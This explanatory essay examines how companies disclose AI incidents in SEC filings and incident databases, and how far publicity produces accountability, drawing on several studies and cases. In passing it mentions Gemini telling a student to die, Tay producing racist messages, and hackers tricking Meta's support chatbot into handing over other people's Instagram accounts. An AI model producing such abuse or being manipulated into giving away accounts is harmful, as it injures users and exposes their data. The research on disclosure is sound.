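Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, have to describe their main risks in an annual report, and most update the description quarterly. These filings suit a study of disclosure because they are public, regular and compulsory, and companies can be held liable for misleading statements in them.

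The duty covers only material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Suppose the bank that wrongly refused 300 loan applicants were registered with the SEC. One woman could lose her flat because of the refusals without the bank's profits being affected enough for an investor to care. If a regulator then threatened a large fine, the same refusals might become material.

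This standard is called financial materiality. Under impact materiality, a company would also report risks to other people, even if those risks never cost it anything. Double materiality requires both. AIAAIC wants people to be able to understand a system's impact, so its demands are closer to impact materiality than to the rule that US companies follow.

### Warnings before and after an incident

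Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from 2016 onward, about two thirds of them from the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They excluded most of the incidents because no SEC-registered company was involved. Of the rest, 1,901 had suitable filings before and after the incident.

They sorted both the incidents and the passages about AI in the filings' risk sections into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. An incident counted as disclosed if the company had warned of that type of risk, even if it never mentioned the incident. They checked the filings in force when the incident began, then the next regular filing and any special report about the incident, which gave four possible outcomes.

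| Risk type before the incident | Risk type afterwards | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Disclosed | 845 | 44.5% |
| Not disclosed | Disclosed | 99 | 5.2% |
| Disclosed | Not disclosed | 7 | 0.4% |
| Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 950 | 50.0% |

The 99 incidents matter most to AIAAIC because a company began to warn of a risk after each one. They are only 9% of the 1,049 incidents where the company had not warned beforehand. Some of the 99 were probably coincidences, since nearly two thirds began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding many AI risks to their filings.

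Companies' own incidents seem to have had little to do with when they began disclosing AI risks. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company. Nearly all 972 came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. But incidents at other companies preceded 98% of them, so years of bad publicity about AI in general may have contributed. The study cannot separate that influence from the effect of ChatGPT.

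### Two incidents at Alphabet

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student who had asked about the problems of ageing adults that he was a burden on society and should die. In January of that year, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that its AI work could create risks, including ones related to "harmful content". In its next annual report, in February 2025, Alphabet kept those words and added "violation of rights of publicity", which was unrelated to the incident. A reader of both reports would not learn that the incident had happened, but it is one of the 845 incidents counted as disclosed before and after.

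In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, threatening their revenue and press freedom. Alphabet did not warn of this kind of risk in either report. The lost traffic mainly hurt the Turkish publishers, whereas an abusive chatbot could drive away Google's own customers.

Across the whole study, companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of social system harms, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. The gap also appeared within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it does not arise simply because different companies cause different kinds of harm.

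Companies now warn about risks much more often. The share of incidents whose risk type a company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Social system harms were the exception, with companies not disclosing 99% of them before 2024 and 96% since.

Companies have been far less willing to describe actual incidents. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise an existing warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. After a fatal crash, for example, Tesla revised a warning in July 2022 to name its Full Self-Driving feature. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

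*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reached a similar figure by a different method. It took 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's filings for the following 12 months. Companies identified the incident in four cases and a related legal consequence in three more. In 278 cases they referred only in general terms to the same kind of technology or harm. The seven specific disclosures mostly involved large sums or formal proceedings, including losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving business. The two studies share some incidents, but their agreement makes the rarity of specific disclosure the firmest result in this research.

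### How far the filings can be trusted as a test

SEC filings are written for investors, so a company that omits a harm has not necessarily broken the law, and it may have discussed the harm elsewhere, such as on its blog. The filings also don't cover many AI companies. OpenAI, which does not file with the SEC, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Language models did most of the coding for Allmendinger and colleagues. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 filing passages and agreed closely with the main model (0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). The choice of 24 risk types matters more to the results. In a sample of 94 incidents that counted as disclosed both before and after they occurred, the model classified 43 of the matching warnings as general, such as Microsoft's remark that "AI algorithms may be flawed". A stricter test would have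 found less disclosure, but even counting any mention of any AI harm would have left about a quarter of the incidents undisclosed.

The study cannot isolate AIAAIC's influence. It pools three databases that rely heavily on press coverage, and it has no comparison group of similar incidents that the press reported but no database recorded. If Alphabet had rewritten its warning after the Gemini incident, we could not tell whether AIAAIC's entry, the original news story or a lawyer's concerns had prompted the change.

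### Who reveals an incident, and who answers for it

In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Mogavi and colleagues (2025) used only AIAAIC's records to analyse 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024, nearly all of which AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethical issues. They recorded who first made each incident public. Journalists, authorities and researchers revealed 53%, and victims and the general public revealed 38%. Developers revealed 3%, or 6% together with deployers and organisations holding large datasets, although the paper's discussion gives the combined figure as less than 5%.

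These figures partly fill a gap in AIAAIC's 2021 statement, which listed the ways that outsiders learn about systems but not how common each was. Two of the listed routes were rare, with whistleblowers accounting for only three cases and white-hat hackers for two. AIAAIC would miss a fault that a company reported on its own website if no journalist noticed, so companies may disclose faults somewhat more often than the 6% figure indicates.

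Hadan and colleagues traced 58% of the incidents to decisions by organisations. The most common cause, in 40% of all incidents, was a lack of informed consent or transparency. Li and colleagues attributed only three of 499 cases to a lack of transparency, but the two studies counted different things. Hadan and colleagues chose privacy and ethical cases and grouped missing consent with a lack of transparency, so many of their examples concern companies that reused people's data without telling them. Their result is good evidence for AIAAIC's demand that people should know when a system affects them, but offers less support for its demand that people should understand how the system works.

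Hadan and colleagues found legal action or penalties in 21% of cases, corrective measures by developers in 10%, and restrictions on a system or its withdrawal in 8%. They also found four cases in which developers would not correct false output and withheld details of the system from government agencies. Developers who withheld details from officials with legal powers were unlikely to disclose them because of an entry in a database.

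*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023. The editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but only five were official responses of the kind the tag was meant to capture. The others recorded reactions from victims, parents or lawmakers, or quoted a company answering a journalist, often by blaming a customer or supplier. Even in those five, the companies promised to learn from the incident without explaining what they would do differently.

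Richards and colleagues found a weak pattern in which incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when one known organisation had both developed and deployed the system. Such cases made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with tagged responses. Cases with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of incidents but 29% of those with responses. The responses in these cases came from people other than the developer or deployer. After fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, parents organised, the police investigated, and the state promised new legislation.

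Companies seemed to respond more seriously when a regulator or court had power over the case, or when the victim had some power of its own. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay produced racist messages for ordinary users, but it opened an inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. These comparisons cover only a handful of cases that differed in many other ways, so they suggest what may matter but are not enough to predict what a company will do.

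### Two cases where publicity worked

Publicity has changed companies' behaviour in other settings. The best evidence comes from American mines. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mine owners registered with the SEC had to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with those of owners not subject to the rule. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an account from Chicago Booth, the business school where three of the four researchers worked. Productivity also fell, by 0.9%.

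A government website had already been publishing these records, much as AIAAIC publishes its repository, but now investors saw them. When a company reported an especially serious danger in an SEC filing as well as on the website, mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when the information appeared on the website alone. This is encouraging for AIAAIC because it means that repeating known facts can have an effect. It also suggests that a public database may achieve little until its contents reach people who can cost a company money.

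In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could identify the gender of a face, and found that it did worst on darker-skinned women. They sent the companies the results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft but was still nearly 17 points at IBM.

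In the 2018 test, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. This fits the idea that naming a company makes it act, but it is weaker evidence than the mining study. The first audit did not test either company, so they might have been improving too.

The auditors in these cases gave every company the same test, so Microsoft could see that it had done badly, fix the problem and show the improvement in a second test. Incident catalogues such as AIAAIC's don't provide a comparable score. Counting a company's entries is a poor substitute, because the old entries remain after it fixes its software and no new measurement records the change.

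The law required mine owners to report injuries, so owners could not leave injuries out of the records. Investors also saw the records and could sell their shares. The audited companies appeared in the same table as their competitors, and customers could switch to one of them. AIAAIC's readers, by contrast, usually have to persuade someone else to act.

Neither case shows that publicity makes companies more open. The mine owners published their records because the law required it, and the software companies improved their products. Safer mines and fairer software are arguably more valuable than disclosure, but AIAAIC would need different evidence to show that publicity leads companies to explain their systems voluntarily.

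### Seeing a system and having power over it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a more basic objection to transparency in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), arguing that people can see a system without gaining any power over it. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) cites them for the point that even full transparency about an algorithm or a dataset might do little for accountability. Ordinary people often lack the knowledge or resources to challenge what they see, and knowing about a harm may not help if no law covers it. Selective transparency can also give people a false sense of security. Richards and colleagues apply the objection to incidents, arguing that a company can be so powerful that exposing something shameful does not force it to respond properly.

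The studies of filings are consistent with this. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can sometimes complain, sue or switch to another company, and companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for somewhat under half of these incidents. Hardly anyone can sue over damage to public debate, and companies almost never disclosed that risk. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore suggest that companies disclose harms in filings when somebody can make them pay for those harms. This remains an interpretation because they did not measure what the incidents cost. If it is right, accountability would have to come before much of the disclosure, which reverses part of the sequence AIAAIC describes.

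The best reply is that transparency is a first step, because nobody can punish a failure without knowing about it. Aula and Erkkilä list the first-step view among the competing views of how transparency relates to accountability. The mining case supports it, because investors already had the power to sell and used it once they had the information. But this reply justifies transparency only where somebody has the power to act on what is disclosed. Pownall and Kanayama seem to accept this, since their 2025 demands covered accountability as well as transparency.

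### Why companies may stop writing things down

Greater accountability could also make companies more secretive. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would collect and share incidents of their own. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026), he wrote that after eight years this had not happened as he hoped, and that the effort was "likely at an impasse" without a more pragmatic approach.

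He blames liability law. A victim's lawyer would want a company's honest internal account of what went wrong, and could seek it through legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents. The companies that best understand their failures therefore have the strongest reason not to document them. The legal risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

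This may explain why companies publish few accounts of incidents but many general warnings, which help protect them from investors who might later say they were not told about a risk. Such warnings do not always protect them. The SEC has settled charges against companies, including Facebook, for presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. Facebook's case, which concerned the misuse of user data, is a better example of a company presenting actual harm as only a possibility than anything in Pownall and Kanayama's article.

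McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This might well make products safer, but the public would know no more than before. He wants a blameless culture like aviation's, where people report mistakes because they do not expect punishment, whereas AIAAIC wants companies to be held accountable for harm. These aims conflict when the same document would help engineers prevent another failure and help someone harmed by an earlier one.

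A legal duty to report would ease the conflict, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent. McGregor thinks such a duty would be hard to establish for harm in general, since governments would be collecting evidence against powerful companies. He recommends that governments start with security incidents, which they already know how to handle and which cause less political trouble. A register of security incidents would include the April 2026 case in which hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them other people's Instagram accounts, but not the bank's 300 refusals, because nobody attacked the bank's software.
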